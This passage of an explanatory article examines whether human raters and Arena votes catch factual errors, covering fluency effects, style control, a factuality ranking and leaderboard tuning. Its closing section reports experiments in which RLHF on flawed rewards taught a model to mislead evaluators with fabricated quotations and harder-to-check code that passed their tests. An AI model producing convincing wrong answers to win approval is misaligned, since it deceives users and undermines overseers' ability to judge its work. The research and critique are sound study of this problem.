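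Wu and Aji also asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, but this barely improved the crowd workers' judgments. On accuracy alone, short correct answers got a rating of 963 and short answers with several major errors got 955, which means the workers were almost equally likely to prefer either. Asking specifically about truth evidently isn't enough when workers don't read the answers properly, although the research on repeated statements had suggested it could make people more careful.

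The panel's verdicts aren't a standard of truth either. On the pairs both groups judged, the panel's agreement with the crowd was 0.08, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Its agreement with GPT-4 as a judge was 0.09. GPT-4 separated correct answers from those with major errors more sharply than either group of people, but it sometimes chose an answer with major errors over a short correct one even when its explanation listed the errors.

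### What makes readers believe an answer

Readers may care more about the truth than raters, who judge answers to other people's questions, but readers usually see only one answer and can't compare it with others. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) describes an experiment in which 81 people judged both true texts and fluent hallucinations. Without added signals, they rated the hallucinations 6.28 on average and the true texts 5.78. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43), and the sample is too small to rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart.

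In 2026, researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands compared the effects of fluency and accuracy, using chatbots that were either fluent or curt and gave either correct or hallucinated information. The participants had first passed a quiz on the subject. According to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, people rated a fluent chatbot with wrong information as highly as a curt one with correct answers.

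The tie suggests that participants gave some credit for accuracy and about as much for eloquence. If only fluency had mattered, the eloquent chatbot should have come out ahead. The result is still worrying because developers can often make a model more eloquent with much less effort than it takes to make it more accurate.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, asked people how likely a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

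Steyvers and colleagues then changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer. People's estimates of the model's accuracy became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So readers do respond to expressed doubt when it is informative. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the cautious tone came from an instruction and did not depend on the model's confidence in its answer.

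A friendly, conversational manner can also make false information seem more credible. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each chose a question from a prepared set and received false information from either a more or a less conversational chatbot. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People who saw the more conversational version were more likely to find the information credible.

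Because every participant received false information, the experiment can't show whether a conversational manner makes people worse at telling true from false. A conversational manner may just make people trust everything more, including correct advice. Whether that would help or harm them depends on how often the chatbot is right.

A pleasant manner doesn't always make people more gullible. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin had people take a difficult quiz with a chatbot and found that people were less susceptible to its hallucinations when it was polite. Politeness isn't the same as a conversational style, and a quiz differs from a health question, so both findings can be right. But together they make the general effect of tone hard to predict.

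### Readers who catch errors

Readers can often tell a major error from a minor one. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people answers that were genuine, contained a minor hallucination or contained a major one. People rated the genuine answers most accurate and those with major hallucinations least accurate. Their likes and shares followed the same order, so in this study people preferred the more accurate answers.

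Half of the design also tested a warning that answers might be inaccurate. The warning made people better at detecting hallucinations and had no significant effect on how truthful they found the genuine answers. This is more encouraging than the research on repeated statements, where general warnings made no detectable difference. But the tasks differ, because a person who reads one answer straight after a warning can apply it at once, whereas participants in the repetition studies had to resist a feeling of familiarity from earlier reading.

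The second part of Liao and Sundar's experiment tested ways to encourage checking. One group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A second group had a button that let them check whether evidence supported the answer, and a third had to click such a button to continue. A fourth group had neither an icon nor a button. McVerry reports that the icon alone didn't lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked to verify. Those people were also less likely to accept the false claims.

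Nearly half of the participants who could choose to verify did so, a higher rate than among the crowd workers above, perhaps because the button was easy to reach and the topic was health. But people who clicked the optional button may already have been more skeptical, so their lower trust may not come from what they found. The required button avoids this problem because participants were assigned to it at random. However, requiring a click is harder in a product, where users can switch to a competitor.

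### Following wrong advice

In *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish skepticism, which is recognizing that a response is wrong or needs checking, from verification and from reliance. A skeptical person may still rely on an answer because checking it takes too long.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) measured how much people rely on a chatbot, using problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which tempts people into quick wrong answers. In the best-known problem from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Across three experiments, 1,372 people could consult a chatbot on each problem. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some problems and wrong on others, at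 random.

Participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of the problems. In the first experiment, those who consulted it followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people without a chatbot solved about 46% of the problems. Access to a chatbot raised this to 71% when it was right and lowered it to about 31% when it was wrong. Access also made people more confident in their answers, even when the advice was wrong.

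Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt a chatbot's answer with little scrutiny and stop working out their own. The behavior may have been more sensible than the term suggests. A correct chatbot raised scores by 25 percentage points and a wrong one lowered them by 15, so on these problems people would do better with a chatbot if it was right more than about 38% of the time. Real chatbots are right far more often than that on short puzzles. Trusting them does harm only when they are wrong, and the experiment made them wrong far more often than they normally would be.

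The follow rates cover only people who chose to ask for help, and these people were probably less sure of the answer than the others. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how everyone would react. The comparison of 46%, 71% and 31% doesn't have this problem because it includes people who never opened the chat.

Time pressure and money changed people's overall performance but didn't remove the pattern. According to Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, participants across all three experiments accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking, or scored higher on fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), resisted more often.

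Participants in these experiments didn't rate answers, so the results don't directly measure preference scores, but they give some indication of how often people notice mistakes. Participants rejected 7.3% of correct advice, so they probably rejected some wrong advice without spotting an error. If they rejected that share of all advice regardless of whether it was correct, they noticed about 14% of the wrong answers (1 − 0.798/0.927). A rater who noticed errors at that rate, and otherwise picked the better-written answer 70% of the time, would vote for a better-written wrong answer about 60% of the time.

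But raters in a pairwise vote see two answers, while Shaw and Nave's participants saw only one. If one answer gives the price of the ball as 10 cents and the other as 5, the rater knows that at least one is wrong and has a reason to do the sum. Raters may therefore notice more errors than readers who see a single answer, but not when both answers contain the same mistake.

### Losing the option of "I don't know"

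A person who can't judge an answer can admit that they don't know instead of accepting or rejecting it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice affects this choice, in five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone was asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers picked details that people rarely describe in writing, so that the chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get them wrong. The three stronger models they tried were often correct on most of the questions, but all three failed on one about a character's vehicle.

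In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without a chatbot and 6% of the time when they could consult one. The chatbot had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with saved answers, all of them wrong. This time, people declined 44% of the time without access to the chatbot's answers and 3% of the time with it.

In the next experiment, half of the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Everyone also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Without money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 among people with no chatbot and 75.9 among those with access to one, but the share of correct answers was lower with access, at 10% compared with 28%. Money made people consult the chatbot slightly less, 4.93 times in six questions instead of 5.44, and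 those with access then got 17% right. The payments didn't significantly change how often people declined to answer.

Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that participants had forgotten about the money, so in the third experiment they displayed the payment rule with every question. This time money raised the rate of declining from 32% to 41% without a chatbot and from 2% to 8% with one. The researchers had predicted that access to AI would weaken this effect, but found no sign of that in any of the three experiments that tested it.

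In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, like the AI summary above search results. In the table, the share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two shares.

| Condition | Correct | Declined to answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| AI advice, no money at stake | 7% | 1% | 92% |
| AI advice, money at stake | 14% | 7% | 79% |

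Without the advice, participants got 27% of the answers right, so some of those who saw it must have given up an answer that they knew or could have guessed. Those who saw it also deferred much more than participants in earlier research on advice from other people, who typically moved only about a third of the way towards the adviser's view.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was almost always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. They had no feedback on their answers, and their experience with other chatbots may have led them to expect a good one. Under the payment rule, anyone who believed the chatbot was right more than half the time would do better to follow it than to decline. The experiments clearly show how much people trusted the chatbot, but not that the trust was careless. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge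 that they haven't tested advice that is usually correct.

Like Shaw and Nave's participants, these people never said how much they liked an answer. Their confidence ratings are more relevant to preference scores, since raters who feel they already know the answer have little reason to look it up. This might be one way fluent answers make raters less likely to notice an error. To test this, researchers would have to record what raters know before they read an answer and whether they check it afterwards. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether people who rejected the advice had consulted another source.

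The stakes were also tiny. The rates in the table imply that people with AI advice lost an average of about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with about 4 cents for people without it. Declining every question would have cost nothing. It is still unknown whether a larger sum, or the risk of embarrassment, would make people with AI advice as willing to decline as people without it.

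## Votes on public comparison sites

Visitors to a public comparison site ask their own questions, and nobody plants mistakes in the answers. Their votes therefore reflect everyday use more closely than votes in a controlled study, but they are harder to interpret because nobody knows beforehand which answer is wrong.

### How Arena collects votes

Arena opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. A visitor who can't decide between the two unnamed models can continue the conversation until one seems better. The site discards conversations that mention a model or its maker, since these could reveal which model wrote which answer.

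Arena's software selects which models to pair. LMSYS's 2024 paper on the site describes a rule that favors pairs whose relative strength is still uncertain. In a simulation based on real votes, the rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the models' chances of beating each other as precisely as random pairing did with 6,800.

By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average. LMSYS expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who like to try the latest models. Since September 2025, the site has removed votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. This should remove votes from people who click at random, but not from people who read both answers and believe the false one.

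### Agreement with more careful judges

LMSYS checked the votes by asking graduate students at Berkeley, whom it calls experts, to judge some of the same pairs of answers. One set of 160 pairs compared GPT-4-Turbo with the much weaker Llama-2-13B, and a similar set compared GPT-4-Turbo with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The students didn't know which model wrote each answer. They were told to check facts with a search engine, and they spent three to five minutes on each pair.

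| Opponent of GPT-4-Turbo | Voters agreed with each expert | The two experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% and 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% and 83.1% | 79.4% |

LMSYS attributes most of the gap between the columns to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. But in the second set, one expert agreed with the voters more often than with the other expert.

These rates look high partly because GPT-4-Turbo usually won. In the first set, voters chose it 81.2% of the time and one of the experts chose it 89.4% of the time. Two people picking at random at those rates would agree 74.6% of the time (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106), slightly more than the observed 72.8%. For the other expert, the chance rate is 73.0% and the observed rate is 77.8%. Voters did better in the second set, where chance would give 67% and 71%. The calculation is rough because it ignores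 ties. Still, the study is stronger evidence that voters can recognize the better model than that they can recognize the better answer in a particular pair.

Later models are closer in quality, so raters are less likely to agree just by favoring the same one. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied a branch of the site where models can search the web. Three experts judged 100 of its votes and agreed with the voters 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% for random choices.

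Miroyan and colleagues also entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary text arena with and without web search, hiding the citations so that they couldn't sway voters. Over 544 comparisons, the two versions came out about even, but on simple factual questions voters favored the version with search (p = 0.012). That preference is consistent with votes following accuracy, since a model with web search should make fewer mistakes on such questions, but nobody checked the answers. Miroyan and colleagues attribute it to the precise figures, dates and names in the search-based replies, which a false answer can also contain.

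### What voters reward

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, looked at individual answers instead of whole models. They took 5,240 votes from the site, leaving out ties and longer conversations, and compared the two answers in each vote on 29 properties. They measured length by word count, and GPT-4-Turbo assessed the other properties, such as politeness and the number of minor, moderate and severe errors. For each property, the first answer got +1 if it did better than the second, −1 if it did worse and 0 if they were equal. They then used a regression to estimate how much each property affected the vote, with the others held constant.

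| The answer has fewer | Voters choose it | GPT-4-Turbo as judge chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% |
| Moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% |

So voters are less likely to choose an answer with a severe error, but moderate errors barely affect their choices and minor ones don't affect them. In the simple voting model, with two otherwise equal answers, these figures imply that severe errors decided about 26% of votes and moderate errors about 5%.

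GPT-4-Turbo has an advantage in this comparison because it also labeled the errors. Four of the researchers checked a sample of its labels and agreed with 85% of the errors it had listed. Wrong labels make any effect look weaker, so voters may be somewhat more sensitive to errors than the table suggests.

Voters most rewarded the absence of severe errors when they asked for knowledge, but rich information, length and good formatting when they asked for advice. They disliked answers that admitted a limit (such as "I don't know"), liked answers that supported their own opinions, and cared little whether an answer corrected a mistake in their question.

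*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* analyzed how 1,500 people described the AI they would like, and 49% of them asked for truthfulness, far more than for any other value. But people who sincerely want true answers can still vote for false ones if they don't notice the errors.

Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer claimed that Dorothy says a line in *The Wizard of Oz* when she first sees the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly placed the line at her arrival in Oz.

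If voters could only choose one answer or the other, random votes would disagree with Surge's about 50% of the time, so the figure would make Arena's voters slightly worse than random. That is hard to reconcile with the 17% to 27% disagreement in LMSYS's study, even allowing for the easy pairs in that study. Surge doesn't explain how it chose the votes, how it treated ties or how many of the disagreements concerned facts. It also sells paid human ratings, which compete with Arena's free ones. Arena has a financial interest too, and has announced an annualized run rate of $100 million.

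### Style control

Arena's first correction dealt with presentation. In 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control, which adds four measurements to the Bradley–Terry model: the length of the answer and its numbers of lists, headers and bold phrases. For each one, the software takes the difference between the two answers and divides it by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) is therefore large between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60 = 0.33) and negligible between answers of 500 and 520 (20/1,020 = 0.02). After a further step that puts the four differences on a common scale, the model becomes

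P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(a − b) + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄]))

Here a and b are the models' strengths, each z is one of the four differences, and each g is the weight voters seem to give that difference. A computer fits the strengths and weights together. If longer answers tend to win whichever model writes them, the length weight accounts for those wins, so they count less toward the models' strengths.

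| Feature | Weight in 2024 | Wins for an answer one unit ahead, all else equal |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% |
| Headers | 0.024 | 50.6% |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 50.5% |

Length affected votes far more than formatting did. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, because long answers also tend to contain more lists.

The correction moved some models many places. GPT-4o-mini dropped from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top model stayed first. Five models had been tied for 6th, so a model could drop many places after losing a modest number of points.

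Style control can't detect errors because none of its measurements depends on what an answer claims. If the two cake pan answers had the same length and formatting, all four differences would be zero, and a vote for the wrong answer would count in full. The corrected strength still includes everything else that voters like, such as a confident tone. The correction may also penalize real quality. LMSYS points out that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer longer and better, and the regression adjusts for that extra length just as it adjusts for padding.

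Arena has since applied the same technique to other influences on votes. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended it to emotional tone. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons midway. It found that people favored the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if a model from the same developer had written the earlier replies, so it added a term for each effect.

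### Factuality in the Arena

On July 14, 2026, Arena launched a ranking that tries to measure accuracy directly. The software draws a random sample of comparisons and extracts the claims from both answers, keeping only those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. For example, it would check a president's age, but not whether the president is doing a good job or the age of a boy in an invented story. Several AI agents then search for evidence on each claim and estimate the probability that it is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of claims whose truth it has already established.

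Arena had checked more than 2 million claims by the launch.

| | Text Arena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons checked | about 130,000 | about 40,000 |
| Claims checked | over 1.3 million | over 700,000 |
| Average claims per answer | 5 | nearly 10 |
| Claims judged true | 87% | 89% |

The two percentages don't show how much web search helps, because Arena automatically sends questions that need current information to Search Arena. Accuracy varied only slightly by subject. Mathematical claims were relatively accurate, and claims about law and government were the least often true.

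Next, the software averages the probabilities for each answer and turns the gap between the two averages into a result between 0 and 1. A wide gap counts almost as a clear win and a narrow one almost as a tie. Special rules apply if an answer makes no claims that the software can check.

| Which answers make checkable claims | Factuality result |
|---|---|
| Both | The answer with the higher average wins, by more if the gap is wide |
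| Only one, and its claims are true overall | Tie |
| Only one, and its claims are false overall | The answer with the claims loses |
| Neither | The comparison doesn't count |

A composite Bradley–Terry model then looks for a single set of strengths that fits both the votes and the factuality results. It minimizes

(1 − w) × misfit to the votes + w × misfit to the factuality results

plus a small penalty that discourages extreme strengths. The factuality weight w is 25% by default. Visitors have to switch this ranking on, and the standard leaderboard still uses preference votes.

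With factuality weighted at 25%, an inaccurate model can still rank first if its lead in the votes is large enough, although Arena says this is essentially impossible. If there are two models, and the fitting error for each type of comparison is averaged over the comparisons of that type, the combined win rate is the weighted average of the two separate win rates. A model that wins 60% of votes but only 40% of factuality results gets 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%, so its lead shrinks from about 70 Elo points to about 35. It would lose first place only if it won fewer than 20% of the factuality results. For a model that wins 52% of votes, the threshold is 44%. The weight can therefore reorder close rivals, but a clearly more popular model can be considerably less accurate and still rank first.

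### How accuracy and popularity relate

Arena found a weak positive correlation between models' preference and factuality scores. Most of the top models by preference lost points as factuality was given more weight. OpenAI's GPT and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's muse-spark-1.1 and Baidu's ernie-5.1 fell sharply.

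The top models would decline with any two weakly related scores, so their decline does not show that popularity comes at the expense of truth. If the correlation were 0.3, a model two standard deviations above average in preference would on average be only 0.6 standard deviations above average in factuality. It would decline as weight shifted from preference to factuality, even though it was more accurate than most models.

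Preference scores have risen over time for nearly every developer, but only OpenAI's flagship models have also become steadily more factual. Google's most factual models in July 2026 were still from its older Gemini 2.5 series. Developers have evidently been able to make models that voters like more without reducing the models' false claims. All these models now have successors, so the order of the companies may have changed.

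Arena's published correlation is across models, so it can't show whether voters notice errors in individual answers. Because Arena has votes and factuality results for the same pairs of answers, it could run a much better test by measuring the share of votes that went to the more accurate answer among pairs of similar length.

### How reliable the factuality score is

Arena's checkers are AI systems, and even a small error rate matters when most claims are true. Suppose that 87% of claims are true and the checkers misjudge 5% of true claims and 5% of false ones. They would then label 16.7% of claims false, and about a quarter of those would be true. Such mistakes only make the differences between models less clear if they affect all models equally. They distort the ranking if they are more common for models that discuss obscure subjects, or if checkers are more likely to accept prose like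 their own. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. It is unclear whether this bias also affects checkers when they search for evidence on a single claim. Arena describes the checking as "very pedantic" and gives this as one reason for keeping the weight at 25%.

Averaging over claims creates other problems. An answer with four true claims and one false one scores 80%. Adding five obvious truths raises the score to 90%, although the false claim is still there. An answer with a single true claim scores 100%. As in FActScore, a trivial error counts as much as a dangerous one.

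The abstention rules also have odd effects. The answer that scores 80% would presumably count as true overall, so it would tie with a refusal but lose to an answer with one true claim. Arena argues that it doesn't need to penalize abstention because voters already do, but voters penalize an honest "I don't know" as well as a lazy refusal. Suppose a model declines a question it can't answer and its rival invents a reply. If voters choose the refusal only 20% of the time, even a full win on factuality gives the refusal a score of 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 100% = 40%. The model would have scored higher with an equally persuasive invented reply, which would have earned a tie.

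A single comparison provides little information, because most answers contain few errors. If 87% of claims are true and errors occur independently, half of all five-claim answers contain no false claim, and in a quarter of pairs neither answer does. Arena's large sample makes up for this. Under the same assumptions, distinguishing a model that is right 88% of the time from one that is right 86% of the time takes about 2,200 claims from each, or some 440 answers. No panel of human experts could check that many claims for dozens of models at a reasonable cost.

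Arena chose the 25% weight, which is not an estimate of how much people value accuracy. Arena also rescales the factuality results so that they vary as much as the votes do. This makes the two easier to combine, but the weight then doesn't translate into a fixed number of votes per false claim.

### Citations and expertise

Citations let voters check an answer, but they can also impress people who don't open them. Miroyan and colleagues examined both possibilities with votes from March to May 2025. In about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether the web page cited for each claim supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The researchers then added the counts of each judgment to a Bradley–Terry model, as in style control.

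In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did much the same on a site where researchers vote on answers to questions about scientific literature. The first 102 voters had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training.

| Feature of the answer | Weight among Search Arena voters | Weight among SciArena researchers |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
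| More supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (irrelevant and contradicting combined) |
| More contradicting citations | no clear effect | |
| Greater length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

Search Arena's voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, which suggests that they seldom opened the sources. But they weren't necessarily rewarding errors, because an irrelevant citation doesn't make a claim false. The researchers who voted on SciArena favored answers whose citations supported the text, marked down those whose citations didn't, and paid less attention to length.

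Expertise may explain the difference, but the sites also differ in other ways. SciArena strips out formatting and gives both models the same passages from published papers, so surface features are less likely to sway voters. Its first voters were trained and had agreed to do a job, whereas Search Arena's were passing visitors. In Wu and Aji's experiment, a more careful panel of non-specialists penalized errors much more than crowd workers did, so part of the apparent effect of expertise may come from care. To separate the two, researchers would have to show the same answers to specialists and non-specialists, with equal time and the same instructions for both groups.

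Researchers also don't always agree. When a second expert from a similar field judged 400 of the SciArena pairs, they agreed with the original voter 82% of the time. When original voters judged pairs again at least two weeks later, they made the same choice 94% of the time. The 12-point difference suggests that researchers have stable but differing ideas of a good answer, which isn't surprising when many of the questions ask for an overview of a field.

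*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, August 2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena votes with a more detailed model. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, whereas Zhao and colleagues had found that more citations gave a slight advantage. The two results may be compatible, because Hou and colleagues held the variety of sources constant, so a higher count in their model mostly means citing the same papers again. Voters did prefer a wider range of sources, by 1.8 points.

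Hou and colleagues also studied 169 pairs of answers that people with doctoral-level training had judged for another project, ResearchQA. In some answers, a citation number in the text had no entry in the reference list, or an entry had no matching number in the text. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. Anyone can spot such a mismatch without opening a source or knowing the subject, so this result doesn't show that experts catch unsupported claims. The sample was also small, and every pair came from the same two models.

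### Tuning models to win votes

A high rank on Arena is good publicity, so developers have a reason to aim for it. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused the site of helping some developers achieve one. They combined records of 2 million comparisons and counted 27 private model versions that Meta had tested on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. A developer could publish the best version's score and withhold the rest. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say their own experience of submitting models prompted the study.

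The first concern is that the highest of several scores is partly due to luck. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a margin of error of ±20 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's win rate from 50% to 51.6%. It added that the error disappears as new votes come in after release. The reply is convincing on this point. Since September 2025, Arena has also marked such scores as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

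Real differences between the versions persist. If the true popularity of the 27 versions has a standard deviation of 20 points, the most popular one will stay about 40 points above the average. LMArena regards this as a benefit because the site helps developers find their best model. Arena has also said it is good when testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. But the "best" version here is the most popular one, which may be the most accurate, the most agreeable, or one whose mistakes voters don't notice.

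The two sides also disagreed about who received the site's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while fully open-source models together received 8.9%. LMArena countered that open models accounted for 40.9% of comparisons. Most of this dispute is about definitions. Singh and colleagues put models such as Llama, whose weights are public but whose training data isn't, in a separate category with 29.7%. The two categories total 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

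Singh and colleagues then trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data. Raising the share of this data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment still shows that a developer can train for this type of test, but neither side measured how the training affected the model's accuracy.

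The clearest case of tuning for votes is Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025, Meta entered a version on the site as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". The site said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version to suit human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons for public review, added the version that people could download, and changed its rules. Arena now limits the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

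In an example from Surge AI, someone asked the customized version what time it was. It replied with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis, but never answered the question. On SciArena, where voters were researchers and answers had no formatting, the public version of Llama 4 Maverick came 37th out of 38 models. Because this was not the customized version, the result can't show how much of the customized version's appeal came from style. A direct test would compare the factual accuracy of the two versions on the same questions.

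## Training experiments: what happens when models are trained on ratings

To measure how training on votes changes a model's accuracy, researchers test the same model on questions with known answers before and after the training. If people approve of more answers after training but the number of correct answers hasn't risen, the model has become better at winning approval without becoming more accurate. A leaderboard can't show this change because it compares finished models.

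### More approval, same accuracy

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind, using three measures of answer quality. True correctness is based on references that people prepared without a time limit. Human judgement comes from people who have only a few minutes. The training reward is an automatic substitute for human judgement, because asking people about every answer during RLHF would cost too much. They suspected that the substitute would miss the same errors people miss, so a model that learned to exploit it would also fool people.

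One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of about 3,700 words. For each question, the researchers kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. They trained the model with two reward models, one built from people's verdicts on such arguments and the other from Arena votes.

The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems, where a program is correct if it passes every official test. But during training, a program needed to pass only the two simplest tests to earn the reward. This rule imitated the light testing that students did in the pilot. Its results had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgments, almost as high as the correlation between two people's judgments.

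Wen and colleagues hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers about the passages, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The first group could read the passage but had only three minutes per question, about a fifth of the time most people need to read a passage that long. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code.

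| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Passages, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The false positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain why those rates rose.

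In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The overall rise in approval also understates the change. If about half of the answers were correct both before and after training, that row implies approval rose by about 22 points for wrong answers and fell by about 10 for correct ones. For Arena votes, the same calculation gives a rise of 17 points for wrong answers and 2 for correct ones. Training therefore mostly made the model's wrong answers more convincing.

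In the simple voting model, a false positive rate of 70.2% means people notice about 30% of errors, down from 53% before training. In the earlier example, a better-written wrong answer nearly tied with a correct one when raters noticed 30% of errors.

Error rates rose for 71% or 76% of the people who judged the passages, depending on the reward, and for 90% of the programmers, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the result. There were only ten programmers, though, and their average increase was barely significant (p = 0.049). When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, the model became more accurate and its remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not the training method itself, caused the problem.

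### How the wrong answers persuaded

Before RLHF, many wrong answers about the passages were easy to spot. The model might switch from defending one option to defending the other, or invent evidence unrelated to its choice. After RLHF, it argued consistently for one option, quoted fragments of the passage that seemed to fit, and invented more plausible evidence. In a question about open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with made-up quotations that gave precise figures for the economic benefits. An evaluator agreed with the answer, citing the statistics as a reason.

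The programs became harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer helper functions (small named parts that let a reader check one step at a time). Evaluators therefore relied on running tests, but each wrote three to five, and the wrong programs often passed them all. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier version's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its error was easy to find, so people were more likely to accept the worse program.

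Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity, but the technique did little better than guessing. It works almost perfectly on a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### What the models could not read

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reported serious problems in the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). During training, the software cut each passage off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the usual length. When they used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to determine the answer, it was not in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models never received the passage. In most cases, the language model therefore had to guess, and the reward model could score only how convincing the argument sounded. When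 they reran the original code, the trained model settled on one letter, A or B, for about 98% of its answers.

They then gave both models the full passage and repeated the training with a reward model based on general human preferences. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%. The reviewers had also switched to a newer language model, asked it to reason before answering and rewritten the reward model's instructions. When they kept those changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text mattered a great deal.

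Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design, because real raters can't check everything either. That is true of many raters, but the original paper calls its pipeline standard and doesn't mention the missing text. A developer who wanted correct answers about a document would let the model read it.

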